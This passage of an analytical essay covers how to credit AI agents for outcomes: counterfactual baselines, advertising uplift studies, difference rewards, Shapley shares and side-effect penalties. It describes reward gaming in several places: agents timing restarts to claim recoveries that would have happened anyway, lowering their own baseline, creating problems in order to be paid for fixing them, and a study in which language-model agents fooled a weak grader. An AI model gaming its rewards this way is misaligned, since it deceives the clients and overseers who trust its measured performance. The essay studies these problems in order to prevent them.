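Letting the market make the decision does not always solve this, even though nothing else can then influence the choice. Dynomight gives a counterexample with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A day before betting ends, the organizer reveals which way coin B lands, and then flips whichever coin has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads.

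Given what people know at the start, coin A is the better choice, but a contract on B is almost risk-free. People who bet on B win if it is the heads coin. If it is the tails coin, its price collapses, the organizer flips A, and they get a refund. A contract on B is therefore worth close to $1 before the announcement, although B's chance of heads is only 59%. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, ran this market. According to Dynomight, whom Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A.

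Hanson accepts that the early price was badly biased, but blames the order of events. People set the price, then new information arrived, and then the decision used it. After the announcement the prices were right. In Dynomight's second version, the announcement and the decision are equally likely to come first. A trader who simply wants to maximize average winnings would then pay p for B, where

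p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41p)

which gives about 74 cents. If the decision comes first, the market picks coin B, although A has the better chance. Hanson agrees that this price is biased too, and suggests holding a new market each day with three options: flip A, flip B or wait.

In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision uses information that the prices lack. An agent that recognizes the 90% days has the same kind of information advantage over an auditor who always says 50%. Hanson would remove this advantage by letting insiders trade and announcing exactly when the decision will be made. A company board might agree to that, but an agent that earns credit from what it knows has a strong incentive to keep the information to itself. Dynomight's warning therefore applies more strongly to an audit than to a well-run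 decision market.

Both accept that random decisions would fix the problem. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept, since making large changes at random would be expensive. If the market accepts 20 proposals out of 100 and a random draw then rejects one of them, 81 proposals are rejected in total, 80 of them by the market. Bets on what happens after any rejection would mostly concern those 80, so the bets would need to refer specifically to the random rejection, as a reader commented under the post. The randomly rejected proposals would then serve as a small holdout group, with a market on their outcomes.

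### Five thousand facts about each user

Most companies have neither a market nor a recorded forecast, so they try to correct the comparison statistically. In advertising, a common method estimates each user's chance of seeing an ad from characteristics such as age, location and past activity. It then compares users who saw the ad with users who had a similar chance of seeing it but did not. The selection term disappears if the recorded characteristics capture everything that affected both whether users saw the ad and what they bought.

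Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, tested such methods on 15 randomized experiments at Facebook. For each experiment, they set aside the control group, estimated the ad's effect from the remaining users as an advertiser without an experiment would, and compared that estimate with the experiment's result. The effects below are percentage increases in purchases among people who saw the ad.

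| Campaign | Randomized experiment | Simple comparison | Adjusted with all available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | 73% | 316% | 37% to 100% |
| Study 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| Study 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −12% to −14% |

In Study 4, an advertiser might have been satisfied with most of the adjusted results. In Study 9, only 6.6% of the eligible users saw the ad, so the system could be very selective in picking likely buyers. Adjustment removed more than half of the error there, but even the closest estimate was over 500 times too high. In Study 15, adjustment turned a small gain into an apparent loss. For seven of the 14 campaigns that tracked purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three.

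The usual check, which compares the groups' recorded characteristics after matching, would not have revealed the error. In all 15 studies, the people who saw the ads and those who did not were very similar on these characteristics. This similarity shows that the matching calculation worked, but it is little evidence about characteristics nobody recorded. For some campaigns, removing the remaining error would have required new data with more explanatory power than all the data the researchers already had.

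More data helped less than one might expect. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and over 5,000 facts about each user, including purchases in the previous month and Facebook's estimate of the chance that the ad would lead to a purchase or other desired action. They used matching and a newer method, double machine learning, which predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related.

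| Outcome | Median effect, experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning differed significantly from the experiment for 75% of the 1,673 results, and matching did so for 89%. Both methods did better when few people would have bought without the ad, and when many users hadn't seen the ad.

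The proof helps explain the failure. Facebook updates its predictions continuously and holds a new auction for each chance to show an ad. The researchers had Facebook's estimate from the first time it considered each user, but not the information behind every later auction, because Facebook did not keep it. They think storing all of it would be too expensive for a company that runs billions of auctions a day. Keeping every input is much more practical for an agent that makes a few hundred decisions a month. The auditor would still need to work out what those inputs implied about the baseline, and to have similar cases in which the agent did nothing.

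### Changes that begin too early

An auditor can find some warning signs without modeling what the agent knew. Suppose a website's error rate is 50% three minutes before an agent restarts it, 40% two minutes before, 30% one minute before and 20% just afterwards. The fall after the restart continues the earlier trend. To look for this pattern, an auditor can compare many restarted sites with similar sites that the agent left alone, using data from before the restarts. An action cannot affect what happened before it unless people anticipated it, so differences in that earlier period are otherwise not effects of the restart.

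A difference at that stage shows that the groups were already unlike each other or moving apart. It doesn't show that the agent arranged this, since chance can also produce such a difference. In the South African cloud-seeding trial, the storms randomly assigned to seeding were already producing more rain. The difference also doesn't show that the action was useless, because a restart might speed up a recovery that has already begun. An action that people expect can also have effects before it happens. If shoppers hear that a sale starts on Friday, they may stop buying on Wednesday, so sales fall before the sale and jump when it begins.

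A sharp deterioration just before the action is also suspicious. If an agent restarts a site whenever its error rate reaches an unusual peak, the next reading will often be lower even without the restart. Likewise, the farmers who hired Hatfield after several dry years had reason to expect more rain without him.

Passing this test is weak evidence in the agent's favour. The test catches an agent that waits for an improvement to begin, but an agent with a good forecast can act before anything changes. The rain machine runs on cloudy mornings before any rain has fallen, so the gauge would show no earlier trend. An agent with a better forecast can act earlier, so its record will show less sign of a trend that began before it acted.

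The time between action and outcome can be more conclusive. Suppose a restart needs at least 90 seconds to have any effect. If 40 of an agent's 100 credited recoveries came within 90 seconds, the agent caused at most 60. Investigators catch some cases of click injection in the same way. The minimum time has to come from knowledge of how the action works, though. If outages usually last an hour and end five minutes after the agent's restarts, the restarts may be ending the outages, or the agent may be restarting shortly before they would have ended anyway. We can't tell which from the five-minute gap alone. An agent that learned about the 90-second rule could also pass the test by restarting two minutes before each expected recovery.

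## Can rewards be designed so that timing does not pay?

An agent has no reason to time its restarts if good timing earns it nothing. Three kinds of payment have this property in principle. Let G be the total outcome over all cases, whether or not the agent acted:

- Total outcome: pay = G
- Outcome minus an estimated no-action outcome: pay = G − Ĝ₀, where Ĝ₀ is an estimate of what the total would have been without the agent
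- Fixed share of a joint result: pay = s × G, where the shares s of all the agents add up to 1

The table applies them to the 1,000-day example, at $1 per outcome and 10 cents per action. In the last row, four agents have equal shares and the other three do nothing.

| Payment | Never acts | Acts on A days | Acts on B days | Data the client needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credited outcomes | $0 | $162 | $50 | Outcomes that follow actions |
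| Total outcome | $250 | $232 | $260 | All outcomes |
| Total minus $250 | $0 | −$18 | $10 | All outcomes and a baseline estimate |
| Quarter share | $62.50 | $43 | $50 | All outcomes and a list of agents |

The agent does best by acting on B days whether its reward is the total or the difference. With a quarter share of the total, it does best by never acting, because an action on a B day adds 15 cents to the total but less than 4 cents to the agent's pay. The quarter share removes the reward for timing and most of the reward for working.

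The estimate of the no-action outcome doesn't have to be accurate. If the client subtracted $200 instead of $250, the agent would earn $50 too much whatever it did, and B days would still be its best choice. But this works only if the agent cannot influence the estimate and the client subtracts it from the total. If the client subtracts a forecast from each credited outcome instead, anything the forecast leaves out can make A days profitable again.

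Li, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Uplift Modeling*, point out that although the total and the uplift have the same best policy, an imperfect policy can score much closer to the best on one than on the other. Acting on A days achieves 90% of the best possible total (252 out of 280) but only 7% of the best uplift (2 out of 30). Never acting achieves 89% of the best total. A developer who sees a program reach 90% of the best total might think it has nearly finished learning when it has learned almost nothing useful.

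Their method estimates uplift from a log that records the probability of each action and includes cases with no action. It divides each outcome by the probability of the action taken. If an agent held back at random on one A day in ten, each of those days would count ten times in the estimate of the no-action outcome. The method fails if the agent always acts on A days, because the log then has no A days without action.

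### Comparing an agent with its absence

When many agents work together, a difference reward compares the actual result with the result if one agent's action were replaced by a default, such as doing nothing:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) applies this idea to routers, the machines that direct traffic through a computer network. Router i's reward, Dᵢ, is the performance of the whole network, G, minus a second term that does not depend on what router i does. Any change in its action that raises Dᵢ therefore raises G by the same amount. Rewarding every router for G alone would give the same incentive, but each router would find it hard to detect its own effect. If 100 routers contributed separate and equally variable amounts, 99% of the variation in the total would come from the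 other 99, and subtracting the second term would remove it.

The paper calls its version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. The designer calculates it by setting one router's part of the record, and whatever that router affected, to zero. This is easier than predicting how the network would have developed without the router, but if other routers would have taken over some of the traffic, the result may differ from what would really have happened.

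Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, note that difference rewards usually require a simulator and that a good default action can be hard to choose. Their method, COMA, instead trains a network called a critic to estimate the total reward Q for any combination of actions. It then compares an agent's action with the average of what that agent might have done, holding the other agents' actions fixed:

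Aᵢ = Q(actual actions) − Σ πᵢ(u) × Q(same actions, with agent i's replaced by u)

where πᵢ(u) is the probability that agent i chooses action u. Suppose the critic predicts 12 points if a soldier in a game attacks and 4 if it retreats. If the soldier attacks half the time, the average is 8 and an attack earns a credit of 4. As with the skill measure for the rain machine, the credit shrinks towards zero as the agent comes to choose the same action every time. It would therefore be a strange way to pay an agent, because a reliable one would earn almost nothing.

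Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four kinds of battle in the video game StarCraft, with a separate program controlling each unit. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% for a similar method that did not hold the other agents' actions fixed. In the last kind, a simple handwritten rule did better than both, winning 63%. All the units received the same reward for the team's performance. If a team were instead rewarded for outcomes credited to it, COMA would teach each agent to collect those rewards.

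### Running a team again

A developer can often rerun a team of language-model agents from the middle of a conversation, which gives a more direct estimate of a message's effect than a critic's prediction. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message, let the rest of the team finish the task several times, and compare the average result with the averages for other messages the agent could have written. Message rankings based on four reruns per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those from a more thorough test using 16 reruns, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs.

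Chen and colleagues also explain why deleting an agent can give a misleading baseline. If one agent normally writes a plan for another, removing it leaves a blank where the second agent expects the plan. The second agent may do badly because the blank is unfamiliar, which would exaggerate the plan's value. Their method avoids this problem by comparing messages with other messages, but it cannot guarantee a correct answer if the result depends on something outside the recorded conversation, such as the state of a live website.

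Luck can also make two reruns differ. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) change one decision by a search agent and reuse the random numbers that determined its later choices. Credit had the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% when each rerun drew new random numbers. To detect an effect half as large, ordinary reruns need about four times as many attempts, while these paired reruns can need only about twice as many. A small model trained on the paired credits got 42.7% of answers right across seven sets of questions, compared with 40.3% for a method that used independent reruns and the same amount of computation.

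The search tool in these tests always gave the same results for the same query. To use this method on the rain machine, a developer would also have to replay the same weather in both runs. Rain would then fall in both or in neither, so a reward based on the difference in rain would always be zero. The Shapley method described earlier did not guarantee this because it could draw new weather when the action changed.

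### A small test with coding agents

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Park, tested whether counterfactual credit makes agents less likely to exploit a weak grader. Teams of three language-model agents solved coding problems together in a chat. The grader, a smaller model, read the chat and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the only source of reward. It never saw the tests that determined whether the code worked.

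Park divided the reward in three ways. Under the joint rule, every agent received the team's score. Under direct grading, the smaller model rated each agent separately. Under the counterfactual rule, a version of COMA, each agent received the team's score minus the team's score after a program regenerated only that agent's contribution. The over-reward gap is the average score minus the share of solutions that passed the tests.

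| Reward rule | Passed the tests | Grader's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Joint | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Direct grading | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The grader was easy to fool. It scored failed solutions 0.61 on average and correct ones 0.73. In one case, it praised a team's discussion and peer review even though the team's code failed every test.

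The study was very small, with one author, one pair of models, five training runs per rule and 50 test problems. The standard errors of the gaps were 0.05 for the counterfactual rule, 0.02 for direct grading and 0.07 for the joint rule, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Another set of problems or a better grader might give a different result.

It is also unclear why the counterfactual rule worked so well. An agent that fools the grader raises the team's score, so it should still earn credit under the rule. Perhaps every version of an agent's message contained similar polished language, and the subtraction cancelled its effect on the score. Park did not test this explanation. The study is only indirect evidence about timing, since none of the coding problems would have been solved without the agents.

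### Paying for uplift in practice

An advertiser that wants to pay for the difference must work out how much each ad added. A purchase may come days after an ad, and the customer may have seen several ads by then. Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Reward*, describe an early method for this. In their model, an ad shown at time h raises the rate of purchases at a later time t by

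β × λ × exp(−λ(t − h))

where β is the expected number of extra purchases and λ determines how quickly the effect fades. β depends on how long ago the customer last saw an ad, because a second ad straight after the first may add little.

Suppose the first ad has a β of 0.10 and a second, shown a day later, has a β of 0.02, with λ = 0.5 per day for both. If the customer buys two days after the first ad, the model attributes about 75% of the purchase to the first ad and 25% to the second. Last-touch attribution would give the second ad all the credit. If a purchase is worth $50, the first ad was worth $5 and the second $1.

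Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that a program can learn these values while it bids. Its total loss, compared with the best bidding policy, grows roughly in proportion to H²√T, where H is the number of chances to show each user an ad and T is the number of users. With four times as many users, the total loss would roughly double, so the loss per user would fall by about half.

However, the purchase rate in this model is the sum of the ads' effects, with no term for people who would have bought without seeing any. The method can separate the second ad's effect from the first's, but an advertiser would need to add a baseline, perhaps from a holdout group, to separate the ads' effects from purchases that would have happened anyway.

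In *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) describe a system that subtracts a baseline when calculating its reward. They work for Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports app where users pay to enter contests. The system divides some of the contests into four groups and can enlarge each group, shrink it or leave it unchanged, which gives 81 possible catalogues. Its reward is a weighted sum of the changes, relative to the standard catalogue, in revenue, short-term activity and a predictor of long-term use.

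Users spend more during a major tournament whatever catalogue they see. A system that learned from revenue alone could attribute the extra spending to the catalogue it was showing. Comparing its users with users who see the standard catalogue under the same conditions removes the tournament's effect. When the data for a small group of users show no clear difference, the system uses the estimate for a larger group.

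In a randomized test with six million users in early 2025, the system raised revenue by 0.42% (p = 0.041). After Dream11 extended it to all users that May, the measured gain was 0.51% (p = 0.034). The number of daily users did not change significantly. These are useful gains for a large company, but the test compared the system with Dream11's previous one, which differed in other ways too, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from rewarding uplift.

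### How agents can lower their own baseline

An agent rewarded for the difference between the result and a baseline can gain by improving the result or by making the baseline worse. The proof for difference rewards rules out the second option by assuming that the agent cannot affect the baseline, but that assumption has often failed in real payment schemes.

HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste when they make a refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, plants in developing countries could sell credits for destroying it. The credits could be worth more than the cost of destruction, so a plant could profit by making more waste and then destroying it. Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits.

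Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) later studied a similar scheme in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that they found a dramatic rise in waste gas at Russian plants after crediting began in 2008. The plants did destroy gas, so an inspector who checked only the destruction would have found nothing wrong.

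Electricity customers have used the same trick. Some grid operators pay customers to use less power than usual when supplies are short, and estimate usual use from an earlier baseline period. In a case before the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agency's staff said the Rumford paper mill, which normally generated some of its own electricity, cut that generation and bought more from the grid during its baseline period. It could then return to normal and claim a reduction. For example, a mill that normally bought 10 megawatts but bought 30 during the baseline period could appear to save 20 without changing its routine.

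The manipulation can also happen shortly before the measurement. According to a FERC order, witnesses told a grid operator that the Camden Yards baseball stadium in Baltimore had turned on its lights on the day of an emergency event in September 2010. The Troutman Energy Report says FERC's enforcement staff found that the company managing the stadium's payments had told the stadium to use more electricity before a test, so that the reduction would look larger.

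Schneider proposed setting the HFC-23 baseline from an ambitious fixed benchmark instead of each plant's own record. A plant cannot raise that benchmark by producing more waste, but it may become inaccurate as conditions change. A random holdout reflects current conditions, although an agent with access to the withheld cases could still damage them. Rewarding the agent for the total outcome removes the incentive to do so, provided the total includes every case and period the agent could affect.

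Some buyers don't estimate a baseline. In US electricity markets, sellers of energy-efficiency programmes earn payments on the assumption that customers would not have installed efficient appliances without the programmes. Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See* reports FERC's finding that two market operators did not meaningfully require sellers to show this. A seller could therefore earn money from appliances that people were going to buy anyway, without manipulating anything.

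### What side-effect penalties suggest

AI safety researchers have studied the choice of baseline for a different purpose, which is to discourage an agent from causing unnecessary damage while it does a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward that grows with the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline state. They compare three baselines:

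- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Penalizing an agent when the world can no longer return to its starting state can lead the agent to interfere. In one simulation, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to avoid a penalty for something it did not cause.

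The inaction baseline fixes this but can lead to offsetting. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

The stepwise baseline removes the reason for offsetting, because the agent is penalized only once for saving the vase. But it can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by projecting both the actual state and the baseline state forward, assuming the agent does nothing more.

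These baselines protect an agent from unfair blame, whereas a client paying for results needs to avoid giving unearned credit. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers on side effects use baselines to measure and limit an agent's impact and not to judge its performance. Using the same baselines for payment changes which problems matter:

| Baseline | Problem when used for a penalty | Problem when used for payment |
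|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent prevents changes caused by others | The agent earns credit for improvements caused by others |
| Inaction | The agent undoes its own useful work | The client must estimate a long history without the agent |
| Stepwise inaction | The penalty can miss delayed damage | The agent can create problems and earn money by solving them |

Suppose a client pays $1 each time an agent's latest action leaves a vase intact that would otherwise have broken. The agent can put the vase on the belt without penalty, take it off just before it falls, collect $1, and start again. If the client projects both states forward, putting the vase on the belt costs $1 and taking it off earns $1, so the cycle earns nothing. The inaction baseline also pays nothing, because the vase would have stayed safe if the agent had never touched it. For the same reason, that baseline would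 pay nothing to the reservoir keeper in the first section.

But doing nothing is not always a sensible default. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Under a stepwise payment, the agent could earn credit every few seconds for preventing a crash. A client would learn more by comparing the agent with an ordinary driver. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a similar proposal by Kosoy, who compares an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human.

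Lindner and colleagues also point out that offsetting can be useful. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind does not knock over a vase. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem, because existing baselines either allow both useful and harmful offsetting or discourage both.

### When either agent would have been enough

Difference rewards can give no agent credit for an outcome that several agents could each have produced alone. Suppose two pumps keep a basement dry, and either would be enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of zero, although the basement would flood if both were removed. If the basement needs both pumps, removing either one causes a flood, so each gets credit for the whole result.

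Shapley's rule imagines the agents joining one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order. If either pump is enough, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. If both are needed, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each pump therefore gets half in both situations:

| | Difference reward for each pump | Sum | Shapley share for each pump | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
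| Both are needed | 1 | 2 | ½ | 1 |

The Shapley shares always add up to what the group achieved, which makes them convenient for dividing a fixed budget. They are less useful for deciding whether to keep the second pump. Suppose a dry basement is worth $1 and running a pump costs 30 cents. When either pump is enough, Shapley shares leave each owner with a profit of 20 cents, so both keep running and the group wastes 30 cents. With difference rewards, each owner loses 30 cents while both pumps run, so one owner does better by stopping. The other then earns the full dollar. (If both stopped at once, the basement would flood, so they would need to take turns deciding.)

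Exact Shapley shares also take a lot of computation, because they require the result for every possible combination of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations and twenty have over a million, and each may need many reruns. Sampling only some of the orders in which agents can be added reduces the computation but adds noise. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that even a simple difference reward requires rerunning the task or using a model to approximate the result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes Shapley-style averaging as computationally demanding for long texts and removes one agent's contribution at a time instead. This takes less computation, but it would give both redundant pumps zero credit.

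Outcomes that would have happened anyway are a similar case, in which the other sufficient cause is natural. Suppose a restart always ends a website's outage, but 90% of the outages an agent chooses would have ended at the same time on their own. The restart's true contribution is 0.1 recoveries on average. If the client treats natural recovery as another member of the team, the agent gets half the credit for the 90% and full credit for the rest, an average of 0.55 recoveries per restart. If the client pays $1 per credited recovery and a restart costs the agent 30 cents, the agent profits from restarts that are worth only 10 cents each on average.

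To avoid crediting agents for natural recovery, the client should count it as part of what would have happened without them and use Shapley's rule to divide only what they added. The Medicine Hat contract, as the Manawatu Herald described it, instead counted nature as a contributor and credited half the rain to it and half to Hatfield.
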